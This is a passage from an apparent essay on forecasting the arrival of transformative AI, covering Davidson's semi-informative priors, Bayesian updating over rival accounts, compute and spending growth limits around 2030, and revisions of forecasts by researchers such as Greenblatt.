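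The other two classes count for less. The first is other high-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020. If each had a first-trial probability well above 1/100, the method would predict more breakthroughs per decade than seems believable. The second is notable mathematical conjectures. The research project AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of work. Davidson thinks this class has the best data of the four but is the least relevant to AGI.

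Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, but he did not work out what those would imply. As he says, the most important number in the model is based on a few loose analogies.

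Davidson's method uses separate inputs, which addresses the complaint that Gott's formula treats all waits of the same length alike. For turning lead into gold, a forecaster using the method would start the count centuries earlier, put more weight on the goal being impossible, and account for how few people are working on it.

The start date also matters much less than it did for Gott's formula. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers the estimate to 0.2% if every year counts equally. When Davidson instead weights each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1%.

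### Why a sceptic hardly moves

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370 after 70 failed years. Ten more failed years lower it only to 1/380. For a forecaster who began at 1/100, the chance falls from 1/170 to 1/180 over the same ten years, about twice the proportional drop.

The less likely a belief made the evidence, the more the evidence changes that belief. Under the 1/300 prior, 70 years without AGI had an 81% chance, and another ten have a 97% chance. Under Laplace's rule, those 70 years had a 1.4% chance, so they lowered its estimate dramatically. With one virtual success, each failed trial lowers the estimate by a fraction almost equal to the estimate itself. Someone who puts the chance of AGI next year at 0.27% will lower that figure by about 0.27%, in relative terms, if AGI doesn't arrive. With half a virtual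 success, the fraction is twice the estimate.

In the formula, initial scepticism has the same effect as years of failure. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 now has the same forecast as someone who has applied Laplace's rule since 1658 and counted every year as a failure. Another year without transformative AI would lower either forecast only slightly.

The sceptic's forecast moves much more when stated as a median date or as the chance of arrival by a fixed date. The median at the end of 2026 is 2395, and another year without arrival moves it to 2397, the same two-year step as under Gott's formula. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 2.6% now and will be 1.3% at the end of 2031 if transformative AI still hasn't arrived. As with Gott's formula, the chance halves almost entirely because five years will remain instead of ten.

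Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason to distrust high estimates but does little to justify very low ones. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gave a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, mainly because it meant believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 hardly lowered the estimate.

### Counting effort instead of years

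If each calendar year is one trial, a year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on the problem. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% rise in all the research ever done on AI, measured in researcher-years, and as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

Davidson uses percentages because of a standard model of research, dA/dt = δLA^φ, where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ and φ are constants. If φ is below 1, A is proportional to a power of the total research done so far, so every 1% more research raises A by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that each such increase is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If each researcher-year were a trial instead, exponential growth in research would concentrate most of the probability in a period of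 about twenty years, which he thinks is far more confidence than is justified.

Changing the definition of a trial means choosing its first-trial probability again. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so Davidson treats a 4% increase in researchers as equivalent to one calendar-year trial and keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300. He took an OpenAI analysis of image recognition to suggest that 1% more research was worth about 5% more computing power, so a 20% increase in computing power also counts as one trial with a probability of 1/300.

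Suppose that computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year. That year contains about 92 rises of 1%, or five rises of 20%. A chance of 1/300 for each 20% rise is equivalent to about 1/5,500 for each 1% rise. Keeping 1/300 for each 1% rise would be a serious mistake, because it would imply a 24% chance of AGI in the first year of such growth.

With five trials in a year, a year without AGI is stronger evidence against its coming soon, but each future year also has five chances to produce it. Which effect is larger depends on the number of failed trials so far. Davidson starts from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training its language model GPT-3. Together these amount to about 220 rises of 20%, each of which counts as a failed trial. If growth has been 2.5-fold a year since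 then, the count at the end of 2026 is about 250. Every row of the table assumes one virtual success, and the last row also assumes that the same growth continues.

| Trial and first-trial probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2037, if none before | Chance in 2027–2036 | Chance in 2037–2046, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.39% | 1.22% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
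| Calendar year, 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.56% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Calendar year, 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.26% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% more computing power, 1/300 | 0.90% | 0.83% | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Ten years without transformative AI lower its yearly chance by about 8% when the trials are rises in computing power, compared with under 3% when they are calendar years. But the extra trials from counting rises in computing power make the yearly chance more than three times as high, both before and after those ten years.

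This holds generally for steady growth. If each of the past T years held g trials, next year's chance is about g/(m + gT), or 1/(m/g + T). Faster growth raises g, which shrinks m/g but doesn't change T, so doubling the growth rate has roughly the same effect as doubling the first-trial probability. With steady growth, the yearly chance can never exceed 1/T, which is about 1.4% after 70 years and close to Laplace's answer. Only growth that speeds up can raise the chance above that limit, because the coming years then hold more trials than the past ones did.

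If computing power stops growing, a year contains no trials in this model, so the forecaster learns nothing when it passes without AGI. The model also gives AGI no chance of arriving that year. That can't be quite right, since researchers could find a better method on the computers they already have. But the first conclusion seems sound, and it means that a year without AGI is weaker evidence during a slump in AI investment than during a boom.

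Davidson calculated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted calendar years. Counting AI researchers instead raised the chance to 8%, using his estimate from the growth in published papers that their number was rising by 11% a year. Counting computing power raised it to 15%, partly because he gave half the weight in that calculation to a much later start date. The result for computing power also depended on forecast spending. With a 1956 start date, the chance was 7% if the largest training run of 2036 cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

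### The 2021 estimate, seen from 2026

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the starting weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered each version's weight in proportion to the probability of AGI by 2020 that it had implied. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI estimates about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050 from the same curve.

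When forecasters allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic starting estimate can lead to a lower forecast later. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and otherwise a 1 in 10 chance that it would arrive in the first year. By 2020 they would have been 67% sure that AGI was impossible. Their chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 5.9%, lower than if they had started with the same 20% and a first-year chance of 1/100. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the 20% rises only to 23% by 2020. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to reject first-year chances above 1/20, because 64 years of failure shouldn't convince anyone that a goal is impossible.

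These figures apply as of the end of 2020. Davidson also ran the model on the assumption that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, which gave a 4.6% chance by 2036. In 2021 that assumption was a judgement about the state of research, but 4.6% is now the relevant figure for anyone who thinks that AGI in his sense had not arrived by the end of 2025. Most of the drop from 8% comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, which would lower the figure to 5.6% even if the yearly chance stayed the same. The last percentage point comes from a lower average yearly chance over those eleven years. Ruling out AGI to the end of 2028 roughly halves the original 8%.

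All of these numbers are far below Ord's and Kokotajlo's 2026 forecasts. Their thresholds differ from Davidson's, but the main difference is that they have seen what AI systems can do and his isolated observer has not. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI, but Ord and Kokotajlo based their higher forecasts on later systems.

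An early arrival would not do much to discredit the model, because even the 1/300 prior gave a 19% chance that AGI would come by the end of 2027. Few single events could contradict a prior this spread out, so its critics have mostly challenged its assumptions.

### Steps, end-points and averages

AI research builds on earlier work, so yearly attempts at AGI are not independent and do not all have the same chance of success. AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson discussed this objection with two reviewers of his report, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. His answers include counting only from when success became possible, and trying models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. In these models, the chance of AGI in the next year starts near zero, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. While it is rising, a year without AGI should raise the estimate for the following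 year, because researchers may have completed some of the steps.

After about fifty years, the step models and the simple one agree to within a factor of two. Davidson concludes that his results depend on his inputs rather than on the form of the model. But the agreement depends on not knowing how many steps remain. Suppose a forecaster learns that three independent parts of the problem have all remained unsolved despite attempts since 1956. Even if each part had a 50% chance of success in its first year, the chance as of 2020 of solving all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single part. Learning that only one easy step was left would raise the estimate just as sharply. Evidence about what AI systems can already do could therefore outweigh everything in the simple model.

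Failure should lower the chance of success at the next step, unless the forecaster believes in an end-point by which the technology will probably have arrived, in which case failure should raise it. Davidson considers the view that AGI will probably take more computation than running a human brain for two weeks, but less than all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, a range of about twenty powers of ten. A forecaster who spreads a probability of 80% evenly over that range gives each power of ten 4%. By 2020 developers had passed through 2.7 of them without building AGI, which raised the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%. The beta-geometric rule can't represent this belief, and Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone who holds it.

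Another reviewer had doubts about how the model treats change. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, someone has to recalculate the inputs after each one, and a government hostile to AI research would change the chances again. The reviewer also objected to reducing so much uncertainty to one probability, which can't distinguish a coin we know is fair from one we know nothing about. The reviewer would keep several forecasts, each with a weight, multiply an action's regret under each forecast by that forecast's weight, and choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

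Davidson replied that averaging is fine for people who want to maximise expected value, and gave an example in which averaging and the reviewer's rule disagree. Investing in AI safety yields 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not investing yields 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted forecasts. Investing therefore yields 0.6 on average, so averaging favours not investing. But the reviewer's rule favours investing, because not investing could lose 2 relative to the better choice, while investing could lose at most 1. Years without AGI would reverse the rule's choice only after they had cut the weight of the "near" forecast to less than half the weight of each of the others.

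## Weighing rival accounts of when transformative AI will come

Davidson's reviewer wanted to keep several forecasts and give each a weight. Statisticians use the term "mixture" for a weighted set of hypotheses, each with its own hazard rate. Most people make mistakes even with the simplest mixture, which has two hypotheses.

### A letter that may not be in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for an important letter. An assistant puts such letters in a desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. How likely is the letter now to be in the desk at all, and how likely to be in the next drawer?

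Let L₀ be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number opened so far. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of finding the first i drawers empty is (n − i)/n. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weight of "in the desk" becomes L₀(n − i)/n, the weight of "somewhere else" stays at 1 − L₀, and rescaling gives

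chance that the letter is in the desk, L = (n − i)L₀ / (n − iL₀)

Dividing L by the n − i unopened drawers gives the chance for the next drawer, L₀/(n − iL₀).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in any of the drawers, but raises the chance that it is in the next one, because fewer drawers share the remaining probability. The same formulas apply to waiting, for example for a late bus that may have stopped running for the night.

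Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, some about the desk and some about the bus. Only 12 students got both directions right, and none got the numbers right. In two thirds of the answers, the student held one of the two chances constant. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. One of them wrote: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk's chance for every empty drawer, which gives 10% after seven empty drawers instead of the correct 33%.

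Forecasters of AI can make both mistakes. If they stay 80% sure of arrival by 2035 as years pass, they squeeze that 80% into fewer years, which holds the chance for the whole desk constant. Others cross off the elapsed years without scaling up the probabilities that remain, and so hold the chance for each drawer constant.

Subjects did better when the researchers reworded the problem to describe a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. Of 54 new subjects, 18 got the numbers right, presumably because the locked drawers made the "somewhere else" possibility visible. But none of the 54 then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. Sherlock Holmes leaves out "somewhere else" altogether in one story, where he is certain that a pearl lies inside one of six plaster busts. If L₀ is 1, the formula keeps L at 1 as busts turn out to be empty. Likewise, a forecaster who is certain that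 AI will arrive by some date can only become more expectant until that date passes.

### Three accounts of AI

Unlike the search for the letter, which ends at the last drawer, the wait for transformative AI has no set end, and more than two views of when it will come deserve some weight. The following example starts in January 2027 and uses three views. Real people hold views like these, but the numbers are illustrative.

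| Account | Starting weight | Chance of arrival each year, if it has not happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| A: current methods suffice while computing power grows fast | 50% | 20% from 2027 to 2031, then 3% |
| B: AI needs new ideas | 30% | 3% |
| C: transformative AI is far off | 20% | 0.5% |

The chance for 2027 is the weighted average of the three rates, 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 11%.

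Suppose that transformative AI does not arrive in any of the five years from 2027 to 2031. The chance of this was 0.8⁵, or 33%, under A, 86% under B and 98% under C. Multiplying these by the starting weights gives 16.4 percentage points for A, 25.8 for B and 19.5 for C. Their sum, 61.7%, is the overall probability of no arrival by the end of 2031. Dividing each figure by that sum gives the new weights.

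| Standpoint, with no arrival so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 11.0% |
| End of 2027 | 45% | 33% | 22% | 10.1% |
| End of 2028 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 9.2% |
| End of 2029 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 8.3% |
| End of 2030 | 31% | 40% | 29% | 7.5% |
| End of 2031 | 27% | 42% | 32% | 2.2% |

Nearly everything the forecaster learns in these years is about A. Quiet years were likely under both B and C, so they do little to separate the view that AI needs new ideas from the view that it is far off. The odds of B against C start at 1.5 to 1 and are still 1.3 to 1 at the end of 2031. At these rates it would take about 27 quiet years to halve them. From 2032 A and B have the same yearly chance, so after that only evidence other than the passing of quiet years can change their relative weights.

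The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 45% at the start of 2027 to 10% five years later. Over the same period, the median moves about 26 years, from 2041 to about the beginning of 2067. Under Gott's formula, five years without transformative AI move the median by only ten years. The shift is larger here because the survival curve becomes very flat once A's fast years are over, so it takes decades longer to fall by half.

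### Learning and a planned decline

The chance for the next year falls from 11% to 2.2% because the forecaster has lost confidence in A and because A's own rate has dropped from 20% to 3%, as the 2027 forecast already specified. If A's rate had stayed at 20%, the weights at the end of 2031 would be the same, but the chance for 2032 would be 6.7%. The loss of confidence therefore accounts for the fall from 11% to 6.7%, and the drop in A's rate accounts for the rest.

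This split depends on the order of the steps. If A's rate drops first, while A still has its starting weight of 50%, the chance falls from 11% to 2.5%, and the reweighting removes only the last 0.3 points. Starting with the reweighting seems more useful because it shows how much the forecaster would have learned about A if its rate had not changed. With all three rates constant, the fall to 6.7% is the Lindy effect again, produced by three possible rates instead of a continuous range.

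The distinction matters when two forecasters make the same revision. One who was certain of A would go from 20% in 2031 to 3% in 2032 without having learned anything, and would have no reason to trust the model less. One whose estimate fell to a similar level because A had lost most of its weight would have changed their mind about how AI works. If computing power surged again, the first should return to a high yearly chance, while the second should return only part of the way.

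### Why the yearly chance might peak around 2030

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues that the yearly chance of AGI peaks this decade and then "craters". He summarizes this as "It's either this decade or bust", though by "bust" he means a lower probability per year. He argues that AI has improved over the past decade mainly because developers have increased the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year. In his view, such growth cannot continue beyond 2030 because it would require too many chips, too much electricity and too large a share of the economy. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easy discoveries.

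80,000 Hours (2025), the careers charity that Todd co-founded, likewise expects bottlenecks by 2030 and thinks progress could slow sharply if AGI has not arrived by then. The AI Futures Project projects that computing power and the research workforce will grow more slowly in later years.

Patel's slogan has two readings, which imply opposite behaviour before the deadline. In the first, AGI has a 50% chance of coming by the end of 2031, spread evenly over five years, and otherwise never comes. The chance for the next year, if AGI has not yet come, then rises from 10% in 2027 to 17% in 2031 before falling to zero. In the second, which is account A, the yearly chance is constant within the fast period, and the blended forecast falls every year. Patel's own forecast is of this second, softer kind. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any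 white-collar work. If his yearly chance drops to about 3% after 2030, he must give each year before then about 11%.

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates when money for larger AI training systems would run short. The computing power of the largest systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, with about 1.4-fold of that coming from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. A leading system for 2026 would cost $22–28 billion, so one for 2028 would cost about $140 billion and one for 2030 about $770 billion. Nesov considers $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase Nesov expected between 2022 and 2028 would take until about 2050.

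A forecaster has to say how slower growth in computing power lowers the yearly chance of arrival. One simple assumption is that every doubling of computing power has the same chance of producing transformative AI. Growth of 3.55-fold a year is 1.8 doublings and growth of 1.4-fold a year is about half a doubling, so A's rate would fall from 20% to about 5%. Reaching the example's 3% requires assuming that algorithms also improve more slowly.

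Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect this. They model the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computation. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental computation. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows both sources of progress, and halving its growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

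As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, as their model requires, but levelled off somewhat at the high end. They consider this limited evidence. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates may be too late. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check. Even if the dates are too late, growth in time horizons could still be linked to growth in computation.

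### Replies to the argument for a peak

Some of Nesov's readers thought he had made the slowdown too sharp. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, so that computing power would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov reached the same figure by letting investment grow 10% a year, and moved the date of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. If each doubling carries the same chance, A's rate after 2031 would then be about 7%, and the blended chance for 2032 would be 3.2% instead of 2.2%. Another commenter objected that better chips depend on rising spending on chip research, so a plateau in spending could nearly halt hardware progress too. Nesov answered that the current boom might still improve chips in the 2030s, because advances in that industry take many years.

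AI progress may also slow later than growth in computing power does, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and algorithms keep improving for a while on existing computers. One commenter therefore expected that if growth in computing power slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. This is a reason to end A's fast period in 2031, a year or two after the dates that Patel and Nesov give for the limits themselves.

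The most serious challenge comes from people who expect AI to take over AI research. An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to Patel, agreed with much of his essay but expected algorithms to improve much faster once AI could outdo the best human programmers. Discoveries that seem due in 2032 at today's pace would then come within months of that milestone. Whitfill and colleagues rule out such a takeoff by assuming that computing power limits experiments and that more researchers would not help. A forecaster who accepts the reply should give A a yearly chance that rises through the late 2020s instead of staying at 20%, so five years without transformative AI would count even more heavily against A.

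### Growth limits and the figures for 2026

By some measures, the fastest growth is already over. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence suggests further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The largest single data centres have grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55.

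In autumn 2026, Nesov estimated in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that developers could build models with up to about 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. If every such increase had the same chance of producing transformative AI, the yearly chance would have peaked in 2026 and would fall to about a quarter of its peak by 2032. This decline would start earlier than account A's sudden drop and be more gradual.

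Money seems likely to limit AI's growth before technology does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that exponential growth in computing power, algorithms and data is technically feasible until around 2030, though experts disagree about what happens after that. But capital spending at five of the largest technology companies has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June that, on those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Nesov's training system for 2030 would cost more than the July estimate.

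When spending overtakes operating cash flow, companies can still borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. But if lenders and shareholders eventually hold spending growth to the 23% growth of operating cash flow, and computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, capacity would still grow about 1.7-fold a year. With today's spending growth, the same calculation gives 2.4-fold, close to what Epoch AI observes. The number of doublings per year would fall by a little over a third, a much milder slowdown than the nearly fourfold one in Nesov's original post.

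Spending growth at individual AI companies has further to fall. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of its computing costs at fourfold a year. At that pace, its spending would reach an annual rate of about $2.5 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, which is about a third of what the American economy now produces. Spending can't keep growing this fast until the end of 2031 unless AI has transformed the economy first, but slower growth can last that long, especially as chips and software designed for AI agents get more out of the hardware. In the past year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

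The 2026 figures therefore support a decline in A's rate around 2030, but not specifically to 3%. A forecaster who relies on them alone might prefer a decline to between 5% and 12%. With A's rate at 12%, the blended chance for 2032 would be 4.6%, about twice the figure in the example.

### The case that ideas set the pace

Under account B, growth in computing power has little effect on when transformative AI arrives, so there is no reason to expect the yearly chance of its arrival to peak around 2030. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from July 2025, Tsvi argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an immense search, and human researchers have found only a few. He doesn't think success at more and more tasks shows that the remaining ideas are within reach. Language models learn from vast amounts of human text and need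 far more data than a person to learn the same thing. In his view, they also do badly at anything truly new.

His opponent, Abram, accepted many of these shortcomings but pointed out that AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on people's ratings of its answers as well as on raw text. In September 2024 it released a model that had learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable solutions. Abram expected more major changes like these two, which came less than two years apart. He added that AI doesn't need every human ability before it can speed up AI research, and that a company whose idea fails can try another.

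Some of the evidence in that debate is now out of date. Abram's examples of failure included language models that could explain mathematics but made basic mistakes when applying it to new cases. By August 2026, according to Epoch AI, 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. B's supporters now have a better case on learning and messy work. Patel thinks the great weakness of AI systems is that they don't improve with practice on the job as human employees do. He argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a humanlike learner were close, companies would have little reason to train models on one checkable skill after another, as they do now. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

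Current forecasts rarely match one account exactly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in 2026 that there was a little under a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is more than 10% a year, close to the blended 11% in the example, though for a different threshold. The previous estimate was around 15%, and it rose because of what AI systems had done in the meantime.

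Some forecasters are far more sceptical than account C. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at perhaps less than 1 in 10,000, whereas account C gives about 3% for the six years from 2027. This difference hardly matters in the near term, because setting C's rate to zero lowers the blended chance for 2032 only from 2.2% to 2.0%. As with Davidson's sceptic, years without AGI would hardly change a forecast this low, but an arrival in 2029 would almost refute it.

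### How much depends on the starting weights

Nobody can calculate the starting weights from data. In the debate with Tsvi, Abram admitted that his median forecast for superintelligence had ranged from a few years to several decades, depending on whom he had been talking to. The example is therefore worth running with other weights.

| Starting weights of A, B and C | Chance in 2027 | Weight of A at the end of 2031 | Chance in 2032 | Chance in 2032 if A's rate stays at 20% |
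|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 19.1% | 88% | 2.9% | 17.8% |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 16.5% | 60% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 11.0% | 27% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 5.4% | 8% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

If A's rate drops to 3%, forecasters who began far apart all end up between 1.8% and 2.9%. This agreement comes from the assumptions, because under every account the rate is then at most 3% a year, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest component. If A's rate stays at 20%, the starting weights still matter a lot after five years. A forecaster who began 95% sure of A is still 88% sure of it, because even under A there was a one in three chance of five years without transformative AI. For most people, then, how A's rate changes deserves at least as much thought as the weight they give to A.

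### Accounts missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides the weight among the listed hypotheses, so an unlisted account gets none. All three accounts in the example have a yearly chance that stays level or falls, so the blended chance can only fall. But other plausible accounts have a rising chance. Nesov describes a path on which AI takes over the routine work of building its successors, possibly with the systems of 2031 to 2033. It might keep improving this way for years before anything much more capable than people appears. He thinks forecasters tend to ignore the possibility of those slow years and also that of a sudden leap at some point.

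Suppose we add an account D, with a yearly chance of 2% through 2031 and 15% after that. We give it a weight of 10% and shrink the other weights in proportion. The chance for 2027 barely changes, from 11% to 10.1%. But five quiet years raise D's weight to 14%, because it gave such years a high probability, and the chance for 2032 is then 4.0%, nearly double what it would be without D.

This is Holmes's mistake in a less obvious form. A forecaster who considers only the three original accounts will conclude by 2032 that the danger of an imminent arrival has mostly passed, when only the danger described by one of them has. A forecaster should check at the start whether any serious view implies a yearly chance that rises after the expected peak, and include it if so. Adding it in 2032 would mean choosing its weight after seeing which years were quiet. Forecasters shouldn't invent an account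 for every possible date, though, since each one takes weight from the others.

### Accounts that change after their dates have passed

The example ties A's high rate to fast growth in computing power, and assumes that this growth ends in 2031. If it continues, a forecaster may fairly keep A's rate at 20%, because A implied a high rate for as long as the growth lasted. The chance for 2032 is then 6.7%. But A's weight should still be 27%, since the five quiet years were just as unlikely under A whether or not growth continues afterwards. If the forecaster moves the fast period to 2032–2036 and also restores A, B and C to their old weights, including 50% for A, the chance returns to 11%, but only because the forecaster has ignored the evidence from those five years. The forecaster could then do the same in 2037.

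Forecasters who are unsure when growth will slow can include that uncertainty from the start. Suppose that in 2027 someone thinks that, if A is right, the fast period has a 40% chance of lasting until 2036 and a 60% chance of ending in 2031. If they still don't know which is happening at the end of 2031, their chance for 2032 is 4.0%, between the 2.2% for a slowdown and the 6.7% for continued growth. Once they know, they can move to the matching figure, and neither step requires them to change what A meant.

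The phrase "current methods" is harder to define than a date. In 2022 it meant training on large amounts of text, and by the end of 2024 it included learning to reason on checkable problems. Suppose a company finds a way in 2030 for AI to keep learning on the job, and transformative AI follows in 2031. A's supporters could say that the companies had changed methods again, as Abram expected, and B's supporters could say that AI had needed a new idea all along. With definitions this loose, both sides would claim an arrival as a success, and neither would learn anything from a quiet decade. To avoid this, a forecaster has to decide in 2027 whether a discovery like that belongs to A or B, and set the two yearly rates accordingly.

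## Counting the year's progress as well as its passing

Each year, the forecasters in these examples learn only that transformative AI did not arrive. Real forecasters also see how much AI improved. In 2026 it improved so much that several of them now expect transformative AI sooner than they did in January, even though another year is ending without it. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a year's progress is separate evidence and can outweigh the year's passing.

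### Multiplying the two likelihoods

For each account of AI, the forecaster estimates how likely it was, if the account is true, that transformative AI would not arrive that year and, given that it didn't, how likely the observed progress was. Following Bayes' rule, the forecaster then multiplies the account's old weight by both probabilities.

The forecaster again gives weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to accounts A (current methods suffice), B (AI needs new ideas) and C (transformative AI is far off). The yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is 20% under A, 3% under B and 0.5% under C. Before 2027 begins, the forecaster chooses a test of fast progress, such as a tenfold increase in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Suppose that, if transformative AI does not arrive, AI has a 60% chance of passing the test under A, 30% under B and 10% under C.

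If 2027 ends without transformative AI but AI passes the test, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.240 for A, 0.3 × 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.087 for B and 0.2 × 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.020 for C. They add up to 0.347, so A's new weight is 0.240/0.347, or 69%.

| Standpoint | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance in the next year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 11.0% | 2041 |
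| End of 2027, no arrival, progress ignored | 45% | 33% | 22% | 10.1% | 2047 |
| End of 2027, no arrival, test passed | 69% | 25% | 6% | 14.6% | 2036 |
| End of 2027, no arrival, test failed | 29% | 38% | 33% | 7.2% | 2056 |

The quiet year alone moves the median six years later. When the passed test is also counted, the median ends up five years earlier than it started. The test easily outweighs the quiet year because one quiet year is weak evidence. It had an 80% chance even under A, so it could be at most 1.25 times as likely under any other account. Any sign of progress that is more than about 1.2 times as likely under A as under the other two accounts will outweigh it. For someone who had given 2027 a 90% chance of arrival, the quiet year would be about ten times as likely under the other accounts, and only very strong evidence of progress could offset that.

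The words "assuming no arrival" matter because under A some of the fastest years end in arrival. Suppose that under A fast progress had a 68% chance overall and every arrival came in a fast year. Removing the 20 points for arrival leaves 48 points out of 80, which is the 60% in the example. A forecaster who used 68% would favour A slightly too much.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, and he has revised his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025, he gave full automation about a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. That August, he lowered these to about 15% and 45% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

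He had thought it quite plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He thought AI might, by August, complete eight-hour tasks half the time on METR's software tests. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Even that speedup might have come from a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large leap.

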